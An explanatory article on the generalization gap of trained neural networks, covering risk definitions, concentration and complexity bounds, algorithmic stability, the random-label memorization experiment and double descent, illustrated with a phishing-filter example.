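# The generalization gap of trained neural networks: what it measures, how it is estimated and bounded, and what it means for safety

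## What are expected risk, empirical risk and the generalization gap?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function does well on a finite set of examples, and people then use the network on other inputs. The loss is a number that scores how bad a prediction is. The generalization gap is the network's average loss on the whole distribution that the examples came from, minus its average loss on the examples themselves. The gap matters for safety because people rely on a model based on its measured performance on a sample. If the loss on the sample understates the loss on new inputs, they give the model tasks at which it fails more often than they expect.

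### The definitions and a worked case

For example, a mail filter might be a network f that classifies each message as "phishing" or "ordinary". Each data point is a pair (x, y), where x is a message and y is its correct label. The simplest loss is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The distribution P gives the probability of each pair (x, y) in the mail the filter is meant for. The training sample S consists of n pairs drawn from P.

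Most of the theory, including the definitions below, assumes that these pairs are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every pair comes from the same P and no draw influences another. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) illustrates this with the eligible voters of the United States. Repeatedly picking one voter uniformly at random from the full list would give an i.i.d. sample. In practice, some voters are unreachable or decline to answer, populations change over time, and it is hard even to say what a random sample of spoken English sentences would be. Similarly, a phishing campaign can send a thousand near-copies of a message in one morning, so messages collected that day are not independent.

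Expected risk is the average loss over the whole distribution:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], for (x, y) from P

Empirical risk is the average loss on the training sample:

R̂(f) = (1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

And the generalization gap is the difference:

gap(f) = R(f) − R̂(f)

Suppose the filter trained on 1,000 messages and gets 20 of them wrong. Its empirical risk is 20/1,000, or 2%. If it would misjudge 8% of all the mail that P describes, its expected risk is 8% and its generalization gap is 6 percentage points. Engineers can compute R̂ from the filter and its training sample alone. They can't compute R exactly because in practice nobody knows P, so they estimate R from examples they held back from training.

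Training therefore tries to minimize R̂. Empirical risk minimization means choosing, from the hypothesis class (the set of all predictors the procedure could output), a predictor with the lowest average loss on the sample. Hardt and Recht trace the idea of replacing the risk with the sample average to an early proposal by Highleyman. The theory of when this replacement is sound goes back to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who began working together at a Moscow control-science institute in 1962. By autumn 1966 they had results that covered infinite classes of predictors, which they announced in a three-page paper in 1968. Bottou (2013), in *In hindsight*, calls that paper the "true beginnings" of statistical learning theory.

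They mainly required uniform convergence, meaning that as the sample grows, R̂ must approach R for all predictors in the class at once. Many colleagues thought this excessive. *Alexey Chervonenkis's Bibliography* (Gammerman and Vovk, 2015) recounts an argument from the summer of 1965 in which the professor Yakov Khurgin held that a probabilistic statement true of every rule must also be true of the rule the algorithm picks. Chervonenkis replied that looking for the best rule is like going to a venereal clinic, because a random passer-by in Moscow is very unlikely to have syphilis but someone in the clinic is much more likely to have it.

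Vapnik introduced the framework to neural-network researchers in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (1991). He wrote that uniform convergence over the full class of predictors is necessary and sufficient for empirical risk minimization to be consistent, meaning that the risk of the chosen predictor approaches the lowest risk in the class as the sample grows. He also warned that when the sample is small relative to the capacity of the class, even zero training errors do not guarantee a low probability of error.

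### A small gap is not a low risk

Rearranging the definition gives R(f) = R̂(f) + gap(f). This is a tautology, as Hardt and Recht note, but it shows that a low expected risk requires both a good fit to the sample and a small gap. They give the example of a predictor that always outputs 0, which generalizes perfectly well but is almost always useless. *Learning Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds from Optimization* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point with an untrained network, whose error is about equally high on training data and new data.

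The table compares four invented predictors for the same mail, half of it phishing, with the same 1,000 training messages.

| Predictor | Empirical risk | Expected risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network with random weights | 51% | 50% | −1 point |
| Pure memorizer: stores the 1,000 answers and tosses a coin for any other message | 0% | 50% | 50 points |
| Underfitted model: one crude rule about links | 24% | 25% | 1 point |
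| Good model | 2% | 3% | 1 point |

The untrained network's weights do not depend on the sample, so for this network the training messages are like any other messages, and the one-point difference between its empirical and expected risk is due to chance. A gap can be negative in this way. The memorizer makes no errors on the training messages but has no skill on new ones. Because its empirical risk is zero, its gap equals its expected risk. The underfitted model and the good one both have a gap of one point, but the underfitted model makes about eight times as many errors on new mail, so the gap alone is not enough to tell them apart.

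### Quantities that go by similar names

Papers use "generalization error" for two different quantities. Tan and colleagues use it for the expected risk R and call the difference between expected and empirical risk the "generalization gap". Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, use "generalization error" for that difference, as do recent papers such as *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) and *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds* (2026). The mail filter's generalization error is therefore 8% under the first definition and 6 percentage points under the second, so readers need to check which one a paper uses.

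Excess risk measures how much worse a predictor is than the best one available, with both scored on the full distribution. Hardt and Recht mention that some writers also use the term for the generalization gap, but that is a different comparison. Xu and Raginsky use the best predictor in the hypothesis class as the benchmark. If that is the good model from the table, the filter's excess risk is 8 − 3 = 5 points. Rosasco's MIT lecture slides, *Learning bounds for ERM*, use the best function of any kind. If 1% of messages are so ambiguous that even an ideal rule gets them wrong, the filter's excess risk by that standard is 8 − 1 = 7 points.

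When training finds the minimum of the empirical risk, though, the average excess risk is at most the average gap. The trained predictor f then has a training loss no higher than that of the best predictor in the class. Averaged over samples, the best predictor's training loss equals its expected risk, because the choice of that predictor doesn't depend on the sample. So on average R̂(f) is at most the lowest expected risk in the class, and subtracting both from R(f) gives the result. A theorem that limits the average gap therefore also limits how far, on average, training can fall short of the best available predictor.

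Experimental papers usually report test loss minus training loss. Ballester, Arnal Clemente and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis*, call this the empirical generalization gap and treat it as an approximation of the true one. With the 0-1 loss, it equals training accuracy minus test accuracy. Hardt and Recht give a typical case in which an image classifier with about 1.6 million weights made no errors on its 50,000 training pictures and classified 89% of the test pictures correctly, an empirical gap of 11 percentage points. Using a different test set would have changed that figure slightly without changing the classifier's true gap.

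The generalization gap can also mean either the gap of one trained model or an average over many possible training runs. The 6 points belong to one filter, trained once on one sample. Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio (2017) stress in *Generalization in Deep Learning* that the risk and the gap of such a model depend only on the distribution, the sample and the predictor. Once the predictor exists, the size of the hypothesis class and what the algorithm would have produced from other data make no difference to them. Much of the theory concerns the gap averaged over all the samples that P might have supplied and over any randomness in training, which Xu and Raginsky write as E[R(f) − R̂(f)]. If five training runs on five fresh samples gave gaps of 6, 3, 7, 5 and 4 points, their mean of 5 would describe the training procedure. A statement about the average does not certify the particular filter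 that somebody installs. Positive and negative gaps can also cancel in the average, which is one reason Xu and Raginsky bound the average absolute gap separately.

### Three parts of the expected risk

A model can have a high expected risk for reasons unrelated to the gap. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, split the expected risk into three terms:

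expected risk = irreducible error + approximation gap + generalization gap

The irreducible error is the loss that would remain even for someone who knew the true process behind the data. For text, it reflects how unpredictable people's next words are. The approximation gap is the model's training loss minus the irreducible error. It can arise because the network is too small to represent the pattern or because training failed to find the right weights. If ambiguous messages make up 1% of the sample, as they do of the rest of the mail, the filter's 8% error consists of 1% irreducible error, a 1% approximation gap and a 6% generalization gap. For the memorizer's 50% error, the corresponding terms are 1%, −1% and 50%. Its approximation gap is negative because it reproduces even the training labels that no one could have predicted.

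For large language models the proportions are very different. Finzi and colleagues observe that when a model passes over its training text only a few times, the generalization gap tends to be extremely small next to the other two terms, so most of the model's loss on new text would remain even with no gap. In their typical example, the training loss is about 2 nats per token (a token is a word or a piece of one, and a nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms). That corresponds to a typical probability of roughly 14% for the token that came next.

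Textbooks often teach another split, whose terms overlap confusingly with those of this one. Rosasco divides the excess risk into irreducible, approximation and estimation error. The irreducible error comes from the choice of hypothesis class, the approximation error from penalizing complicated predictors during training, and the estimation error from having a finite sample. Each term compares two expected risks, and none involves training loss. Rosasco uses the generalization gap only to bound the estimation error, by much the same argument as the one given above for excess risk.

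### The gap depends on the loss

A network evaluated on the same data has a separate generalization gap for each loss used to score it. This matters in practice because networks seldom train on the 0-1 loss, which does not indicate which way to adjust the weights. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct label. Cross-entropy is close to zero for a confident correct answer and grows without limit as the probability of the correct label approaches zero.

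Imagine a second filter that is right on 95% of its training messages and 95% of new ones, so it has no gap in 0-1 loss. Suppose it assigns probability 0.99 to the correct label whenever it is right. When it is wrong, it assigns the correct label a probability of 0.4 on training messages but only 0.001 on new ones. The average cross-entropy is then about 0.06 nats on the training sample and about six times higher, 0.35 nats, on new messages, where nearly all of it comes from the errors. Which loss matters more depends on how the filter is used. If it deletes messages whenever it is very confident, the cross-entropy matters a good deal.

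### Next-token prediction and reinforcement learning

A language model trains by predicting the next token of a text, so an example consists of a context and the token that followed it, and the loss is the cross-entropy on that token. The formulas still apply, but the examples are not i.i.d., since each token in a document depends on the ones before it. Counting whole documents as the examples restores something close to independence, but it leaves far fewer examples. Finzi and colleagues point out that modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents.

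Finzi and colleagues instead use a tokenwise gap, which they take from earlier work by Lotfi and colleagues. For each context in the training text, this is the expected loss when the next token is redrawn from the true distribution, minus the loss on the actual next token. This gives one term per token, so the theory has far more data to work with. The tokenwise gap is also narrower than what most people mean by the generalization gap. A small tokenwise gap means that the model copes with other continuations of the contexts in its training text, but does not show how well it copes with new contexts.

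In reinforcement learning, the model receives a reward for each answer. Higher rewards are better, so the subtraction is reversed, and the gap is the average reward on the training prompts minus the expected reward on new prompts from the same source. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, define the gap this way for language models whose answers a program can check, for instance by running unit tests on code. The training prompts are sampled at random from all possible prompts, and the model also samples its answers at random, so the same prompt can earn a reward on one attempt and none on the next.

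Zhu and colleagues split the gap accordingly. Suppose a model's average reward is 0.79 when it answers each training prompt four times. With unlimited attempts at the same prompts, the average would be 0.78, and on new prompts it would be 0.70. The total gap is 0.09, of which 0.01 comes from sampling only a few answers and 0.08 from the choice of prompts. Drawing more answers shrinks the sampling part, but the number of training prompts is fixed after training, so the prompt part dominates.

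The reward in this comparison can differ from the one used in training. Zhu and colleagues measure plain task accuracy throughout, even where the model trained on a richer objective. Their definition requires the environment to stay the same between training and use, so they exclude live software services and other environments that change. Those are cases of distribution shift, where the inputs no longer come from P.

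## Why does training loss understate the loss on new data?

Training loss is usually lower than the loss on new data because it is measured on the same examples used to choose the predictor. Training favours predictors that do well on those particular examples, and part of that success is luck that doesn't carry over to new ones. The amount of luck depends on how many predictors training could choose from and how strongly the choice depends on single examples.

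### A predictor fixed in advance

Suppose an engineer writes down a phishing filter f before seeing any mail and then runs it on n messages from P. The loss on each message is 0 or 1, and its average over the distribution is R(f) by definition. The average of n such losses therefore has the same mean:

E[R̂(f)] = (1/n) · [R(f) + … + R(f)] = R(f)

Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. R̂(f) may be too high or too low on a given sample, but it does not tend to be too low.

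Hoeffding's inequality limits how far off the estimate is likely to be. For n independent losses between 0 and 1 and any margin ε,

P(|R̂(f) − R(f)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|R̂(f) − R(f)| ≤ √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(3.69/20,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. If the filter misjudges 8% of those messages, the engineer can be 95% confident that its expected risk lies between 6.6% and 9.4%. Hardt and Recht point out that the sample size needed depends on how much the measured quantity varies, not on the size of the population, so the total amount of mail in the world doesn't matter. Because n is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many messages.

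The bound is much tighter for a filter that makes no mistakes. A filter with expected risk above ε would classify n independent messages without an error with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−εn). Setting e^(−εn) equal to δ gives R(f) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n. After 10,000 messages without an error, the bound is 0.03%.

### When the sample picks the predictor

The lecture notes *Generalization*, from a 2024 course on the theory of neural networks, give a simple case of selection in which someone takes 100 untrained networks with random weights and keeps the one that fits the training data best. Suppose the networks are used as phishing filters and their classifications amount to independent coin tosses, so that each has an expected risk of 50%. On 1,000 messages, their training errors will scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and the lowest will typically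 be about 46%. The selected filter still gets half of all new mail wrong, so its gap is about 4 points. Each network's training error is an unbiased estimate of its risk, but choosing the lowest of the 100 introduces a bias.

For any class of predictors, the lowest training error is on average no higher than the expected risk of the best predictor in the class, as the previous section showed for excess risk. The chosen predictor's expected risk can't be lower than the best predictor's, so a procedure that minimizes empirical risk has an average gap of at least zero.

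Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to the winning filter because the messages used to score it also determined which filter won. For any one filter, at most 5% of possible samples are misleading by more than the margin. But different filters have different misleading samples, and a search for low training error tends to select a filter for which the actual sample is misleading. Chervonenkis made this point with his remark about the clinic.

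### A bound for a finite class

One remedy is to make the guarantee hold for every candidate at once, so that it also holds for the one training selects. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves such a guarantee in three steps for a finite hypothesis class H with |H| members.

1. Take one predictor f in H and call a sample bad for f if R̂(f) and R(f) differ by ε or more. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of a bad sample is at most 2·exp(−2nε²).
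2. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. This is the union bound. The probability that the sample is bad for any member of H is therefore at most 2|H|·exp(−2nε²).
3. Set this equal to δ and solve for ε.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in H then satisfies

|R̂(f) − R(f)| ≤ √(ln(2|H|/δ) / (2n))

The only change from the formula for a single predictor is the factor |H| inside the logarithm. The table compares this penalty with the actual selection effect for the coin-tossing filters, using 1,000 messages and δ = 0.05.

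| Filters to choose from | Typical training error of the best | Average gap of the best | Finite-class penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 points | 4.3 points |
| 100 | 46% | 4 points | 6.4 points |
| 1,000,000 | 42% | 8 points | 9.4 points |

The penalty grows slowly with the number of candidates because it depends on the logarithm of that number. With n = 10,000, the penalty is about 3 percentage points for a million candidates, roughly twice the 1.4 points for one. Zhao describes ln|H| as the length of the description needed to identify which member of the class training selected. Identifying one of a million candidates takes about 20 bits, and a predictor that takes few bits to identify but fits many examples is unlikely to fit them by luck.

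Neural networks take far more bits. Hardt and Recht's image classifier from the previous section has 1,649,402 parameters. If a computer stores each one in 32 bits, there are at most 2^52,780,864 possible settings of the weights. That is a finite class, so the theorem applies. The logarithm of |H| is about 36.6 million, and with 50,000 training pictures the penalty is

√(36,600,000 / 100,000) ≈ 19

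An error rate can't exceed 1, so this bound is vacuous. Reducing the penalty to 1 would take about 18 million pictures, and reducing it to 10 percentage points would take 1.8 billion. Zhao also proves a sharper bound for predictors with no training errors, (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/n, which reduces the penalty for a million candidates at n = 10,000 from 3 percentage points to 0.17. The image classifier made no training errors, but for a class of its size even the sharper formula gives about 730, while its measured gap was 11 percentage points, or 0.11.

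### Better ways to measure a class

Counting weight settings gives a looser bound than necessary. The union bound adds up the probabilities as if no sample were bad for two predictors at once, but two networks that differ only in the last digit of one weight have almost exactly the same bad samples. When the weights are real numbers, counting gives no useful bound because the class is infinite. The argument requires uniform convergence, which means that R̂ is close to R across the whole class. An infinite class can achieve this if its members don't differ much on any finite set of examples.

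The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this for classifiers with two labels. A class of predictors shatters a set of points if, for every way of labeling the points, some predictor in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, a filter might plot each message by its number of links and its number of capital letters, draw a straight line and flag everything on one side. Three messages that don't lie on one line have eight possible labelings, and for each labeling there is a line that produces it. Lines can't shatter any set of four messages. If one message lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line separates it from all three. If the four form a quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. The VC dimension is therefore 3, although the class contains infinitely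 many lines.

A finite VC dimension k keeps the number of labelings low on larger sets as well. By a result known as the Sauer–Shelah lemma, the class produces at most (en/k)^k labelings of n points once n exceeds k. For the line filters and 10,000 messages, that is under a trillion, whereas the number of conceivable labelings has more than 3,000 digits. To use this count, the proof replaces R(f) with the error on an imaginary second sample of n messages. Then only 2n messages matter, and the union bound can run over labelings instead of predictors. In the version Zhao gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in the class satisfies

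R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √(C·(k·ln(n/k) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the class or the distribution.

The VC dimension need not match the number of parameters. Zhao gives the example of a classifier that labels a number x by the sign of sin(ax). Its only parameter is a, but its VC dimension is infinite, because sin(ax) can oscillate fast enough to match any labels on suitably placed points. For networks whose units output only a sign, Zhao shows that the VC dimension is at most of the order of p·log p for p parameters. The resulting bound is informative only when there are at least about as many examples as parameters, so it would be useless for a network with 1.6 million parameters trained on 50,000 pictures.

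The VC dimension can also be high because of contrived sets of points that never occur in real mail. Rademacher complexity avoids this by using the actual sample. Attach to each training example a random sign σᵢ, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and find the predictor whose losses line up best with the signs:

Rad(H) = E_σ [ max over f in H of (1/n) · Σ σᵢ·ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) ]

The signs are random, so this measures how well the class can fit noise on these inputs. If H has only one member, the positive and negative signs cancel on average and the complexity is 0. If H can produce any pattern of losses on 1,000 messages, some predictor always has a loss of 1 where the sign is +1 and 0 where it is −1. On average, 500 of the signs are +1, so the complexity is 500/1,000, or ½.

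Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, state the resulting bound, which they credit to Bartlett and Mendelson. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in H satisfies

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + 2·Rad(H) + 3·√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

The rich class has a penalty of more than 1, so its bound is vacuous. For a class with one member, only the last term remains, which is 4.1 percentage points when n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. This is three times what Hoeffding's inequality gives for the same predictor.

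Rademacher complexity can depend on the size of the weights rather than their number. *Generalization* shows that linear predictors with weight vectors of length at most B, on n inputs of length at most D, have a complexity of at most BD/√n, however many weights there are. For deep networks, it proves a similar bound of (2B)^L·D/√n, where L is the number of layers and B limits the size of each layer's weights. Because of the factor of 2 for each layer, the bound is already 4.6 for a ten-layer network with B and D equal to 1 and 50,000 examples.

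All these bounds hold for any predictor in the class, however training picks it, so they have to allow for the worst one. If a network can represent the pure memorizer from the previous section for every possible sample, no bound that covers the whole class can have a penalty below 50 points, even if training never produces the memorizer.

They also depend only on the size of the class, not on which functions are in it. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this by altering every predictor in a class in the same way. Suppose every line filter reverses its classification of messages that arrive at an odd-numbered second. The VC dimension is still 3 and the penalty is the same, but the new class is useless for catching phishing. Its gap will be small and its training error high. A bound on the gap therefore gives no reason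 to expect a good fit, which requires choosing a class that suits the problem.

### Algorithmic stability

Another approach is to examine the training algorithm instead of the class of predictors. An algorithm is stable if replacing one training example hardly changes the losses of the predictor it produces. Stability has an exact connection to the gap, which can be proved without using Hoeffding's inequality or counting predictors.

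Write A(S) for the predictor that algorithm A produces from the sample S = (z₁, …, zₙ), where each z is a message with its label. Draw a fresh message z′ᵢ from P, and let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be the sample with zᵢ taken out and z′ᵢ put in its place. The message z′ᵢ is not in S, so the average loss of A(S) on it is the expected risk:

E[R(A(S))] = E[ℓ(A(S), z′ᵢ)]

The training loss is the loss on a message that was in the training set. Since zᵢ and z′ᵢ come from the same distribution and are independent of everything else, exchanging them changes no average:

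E[ℓ(A(S), zᵢ)] = E[ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), z′ᵢ)]

Averaging over all n positions and subtracting gives the identity:

E[R(A(S)) − R̂(A(S))] = (1/n) · Σ E[ℓ(A(S), z′ᵢ) − ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), z′ᵢ)]

The right-hand side compares the loss on a message when the model is trained without it to the loss on the same message when the model is trained with it. The expected gap is therefore the average increase in loss on an example when another example replaces it in the training set.

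The memorizer and a constant predictor are the two extremes. The memorizer has a loss of 0 on any message in its training set. If another message replaces it in the set, the memorizer labels the original message at random, and the expected loss on that message rises to ½. The expected gap is therefore 50 points, as in the table in the previous section, and more training data doesn't reduce it as long as messages don't repeat. A constant predictor, such as a filter that always answers "ordinary", gives the same answer whatever the training set contains, so its expected gap is 0.

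A filter that always gives whichever label is more common in its training sample falls between them. Suppose it trains on 1,001 messages from mail that is half phishing. One message can change the outcome only if the other 1,000 split exactly 500 to 500, which has a probability of 2.5%. In that case, the message determines the filter's label, so the filter is right about it, but it would be wrong about a new message half the time. The expected gap is therefore half of 2.5%, or about 1.3 percentage points. This is also a selection effect, because training picks whichever of two constant predictors does better on the sample.

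The identity is hard to use because it averages over samples we don't have, so theorists often work with uniform stability, the largest change in loss that replacing one training example can cause, over all samples and all test examples. The expected gap can't exceed this number. Hardt and Recht show that for empirical risk minimization it is at most 4L²/(μn), provided the loss never changes faster than L per unit change in the weights and has upward curvature of at least μ in every direction. The curvature keeps the minimum from moving far when one of the n examples is replaced. With L = 1, μ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.004, regardless of the size of the class.

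Stability arguments can also work where uniform convergence fails. In classification with two labels, a hypothesis class is learnable from every distribution exactly when uniform convergence holds. But Ebtekar and colleagues cite problems with many labels, missing data, and high-dimensional linear models in which learning succeeds without uniform convergence. *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint* (2012) makes the same point about learning problems in general and gives stability the central role.

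It is hard to prove that training is stable for neural networks because their losses lack the curvature that Hardt and Recht's formula requires. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, report that deriving stability limits by hand gives vacuous bounds even for small networks. They instead used software to compute a region of weights that must contain every network training could produce if a given number of training examples were replaced. Their bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than earlier, equally rigorous ones, but loosened as the networks got deeper.

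Stability does not measure how well the predictor fits, so the constant filter counts as perfectly stable although it misses every phishing message. Because the identity concerns the average gap, a guarantee for one trained model needs uniform stability and further terms that account for random variation in the sample. A later section covers PAC-Bayes bounds, which instead grow with how far training moved the model, and compression bounds, which grow with the number of bits needed to describe the trained model.

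Both approaches assume i.i.d. examples, so either can give misleading results when the sample contains near-copies. Suppose a sample of 10,000 messages consists of ten phishing campaigns with 1,000 nearly identical messages each. Replacing one message leaves 999 copies in the sample, so a memorizer that recognizes near-copies looks perfectly stable, but it will fail on the next campaign. For a fixed filter, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of 1.4 points if all the messages were independent, but the margin is 43 points when only the ten campaigns are.

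## Why do networks that can memorize their data still generalize?

The penalties in the previous section grow with how much a class of predictors can fit, or with how much one example can change the result of training. A 2016 experiment showed that ordinary image classifiers can fit random labels using the same training procedure that generalizes well on correct ones. For such networks, these penalties are so large that the bounds are vacuous. Mathematicians have since explained why a perfect fit can be harmless in linear regression. Researchers have several partial explanations for deep networks, but nobody can yet reliably estimate the gap from the trained weights.

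### The random-label experiment

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained several standard networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. They then replaced every training label with a random class and trained the same networks again with the same settings. The pictures now gave no information about their labels, so a network could reduce its training error only by memorizing.

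The table gives their results without any explicit measures against overfitting. On the correct labels, all three networks reached 100% training accuracy.

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, correct labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
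| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

The small Inception network, the image classifier from the earlier sections, improved to 89.31% test accuracy on correct labels when the researchers also trained it on randomly cropped versions of the pictures. When trained on random labels, it did no better than guessing, which gives 10%.

The networks memorized random labels easily, taking only a small constant factor longer to train than on correct ones. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted some of the labels, the network still fitted all of them, and its test error rose steadily toward 90% as the corrupted share grew. On ImageNet, which has over a million pictures in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels. The researchers also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n inputs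 of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10 that is about 103,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception network.

These results rule out explanations based only on the size of the class. A bound based only on size holds for every distribution, including one with random labels. With random labels, the small Inception network has a training error of 0% and an expected error of 90%, so a valid penalty for its class at n = 50,000 must be at least 90 percentage points. The penalty depends on the class, the number of examples and perhaps the pictures, and the researchers changed none of these when they replaced the labels. The penalty is therefore just as large for the network trained on correct labels, whose measured gap is 14 points. For that network, the bound cannot guarantee an error below 90%, which guessing also achieves.

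A bound that covered only the part of the class that training reaches would still have to cover the memorizing networks, because the same training procedure reached them. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularization, such as weight decay, which keeps the weights small during training, helps but is neither necessary nor sufficient for a small gap. With cropping and weight decay both switched off, the small Inception network's test accuracy fell only from 89.05% to 85.75%. The ImageNet network still reached about 90% on random labels with its regularizers on, although AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10.

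Uniform stability doesn't explain generalization either, because it is a worst case over all samples, including those with random labels. It can't be smaller than the expected gap, which is about 90 points on random labels, so it is at least about 0.9 for this training procedure, whatever labels it gets. The average form of stability from the previous section depends on the labels, but it equals the expected gap, so explaining why it is small is the same problem as explaining why the gap is small. Katende (2026), in *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems*, adds that worst-case stability can be poor even when predictions are good. The paper's examples are linear models that fit their data exactly and have low risk, although for a fixed share of samples, replacing one example changes some predictions substantially.

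### Covering only the networks that training finds

The experiment does not rule out a bound that uses the real distribution of the labels and covers only the networks that training produces from it. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, examined the most favourable version of such a bound. They considered only the predictors that an algorithm learns from typical samples, all with test error below some small ε, and showed that uniform convergence can still give a bound close to 1.

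In their linear example each input has two parts. The first part, x₁ = 2y·u, carries the label y, which is +1 or −1, along a fixed direction u of length 1/√n. The second part, x₂, consists of D random numbers that have nothing to do with the label, scaled so that their squares add up to about 32. Training takes one gradient step from zero, which gives the weights

w₁ = 2n·u and w₂ = y₁·x₂⁽¹⁾ + … + yₙ·x₂⁽ⁿ⁾

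The predicted label is the sign of w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂. The first term always equals 4y. On a new input, the second term is random, with a standard deviation of 32·√(n/D). If D is 1,000 times n, the standard deviation is about 1, and the predictor misclassifies fewer than one new input in 10,000. On a training input, the second term is about 32y, because w₂ contains that input's own random numbers. The total is then about 36y, so the training error is zero.

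If we reverse the sign of x₂ in every training example and change nothing else, the total becomes 4y − 32y = −28y, and the predictor gets every example wrong. Yet the altered sample was as likely to occur as the original, because the random numbers are symmetric around zero. Uniform convergence lets us ignore an unlikely set of samples, but it has to be the same set for all predictors. If that set has probability at most a quarter, some sample and its altered copy both remain. The predictor trained on that sample has R̂ = 1 on the copy and R below ε, so the uniform bound is at least 1 − ε even though the actual gap is below ε.

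Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units. The inputs lay on two spheres of slightly different radius in 1,000 dimensions, and the network had to identify which sphere each input came from. Its test error fell roughly as 1/√n. But when they moved each training point to the nearest point on the other sphere and swapped its label, the network misclassified all the moved points, even when the training set had about 60,000 points. They conjecture that deep networks learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have tiny irregularities around the training data.

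Nagarajan and Kolter's result has limits, some of which they acknowledge. It concerns two-sided bounds, which limit how far R̂ can be from R in either direction. In the altered sample R̂ is too high, which would not violate a bound that only limits how far R can exceed R̂. They reply that existing techniques, including PAC-Bayes bounds, are in effect two-sided. They also leave open whether uniform convergence works when training uses explicit regularization. The result does not conflict with the theorem that a class is learnable from every distribution only if uniform convergence holds because, as *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out, that theorem does not address one algorithm on one distribution.

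Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, rescue part of the method by comparing the trained predictor f with a simpler stand-in g:

R(f) − R̂(f) = [R(f) − R(g)] + [R(g) − R̂(g)] + [R̂(g) − R̂(f)]

Uniform convergence now has to control only the middle bracket. In the linear example, g could be the predictor without w₂. Nagarajan and Kolter had considered this predictor and objected that a bound for g does not explain why f generalizes. The decomposition shows that the explanation also needs a separate argument that f does little worse than g on new inputs. Other researchers prove bounds that cover only the weights that one training run visits. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026) explain in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* that this set of weights depends on the sample, so the bound needs an extra term for the dependence. That term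 is intractable for practical optimizers unless one assumes some form of stability instead.

### Double descent

Linear regression is simple enough to show exactly how a model can fit its training data perfectly and still predict well. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes the double-descent curve, in which test error falls, rises, and can then fall again as a model gains parameters. The traditional view included only the first fall, which it explained by the model capturing more of the pattern, and the rise, which it explained by the model starting to fit noise. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew attention to the second fall, which can occur beyond the point where the model fits the training data perfectly.

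*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) reproduces the curve with a linear model whose features are noisy copies of the target y. Suppose y has mean 0 and variance 1, and each feature is y plus its own independent noise of variance 1. We fit a linear predictor to 20 examples by least squares. The table shows the average squared errors, calculated for normally distributed y and noise. Always predicting 0 would give an error of 1.

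| Features | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| 9 | 0.055 | 0.19 |
| 18 | 0.005 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 0 | no finite average |
| 30 | 0 | about 0.1 |
| 100 | 0 | about 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 0 | about 0.004 |

With 20 features and 20 examples, exactly one set of weights fits the data. It often contains large positive and negative weights that cancel on the training examples but not on new ones. With more features than examples, infinitely many sets of weights fit perfectly, and the result depends on which one the method picks. The table uses the minimum-norm solution, the set with the smallest sum of squared weights. It is w = X⁺y, where X is the matrix of training inputs, y is the vector of training targets and X⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of X.

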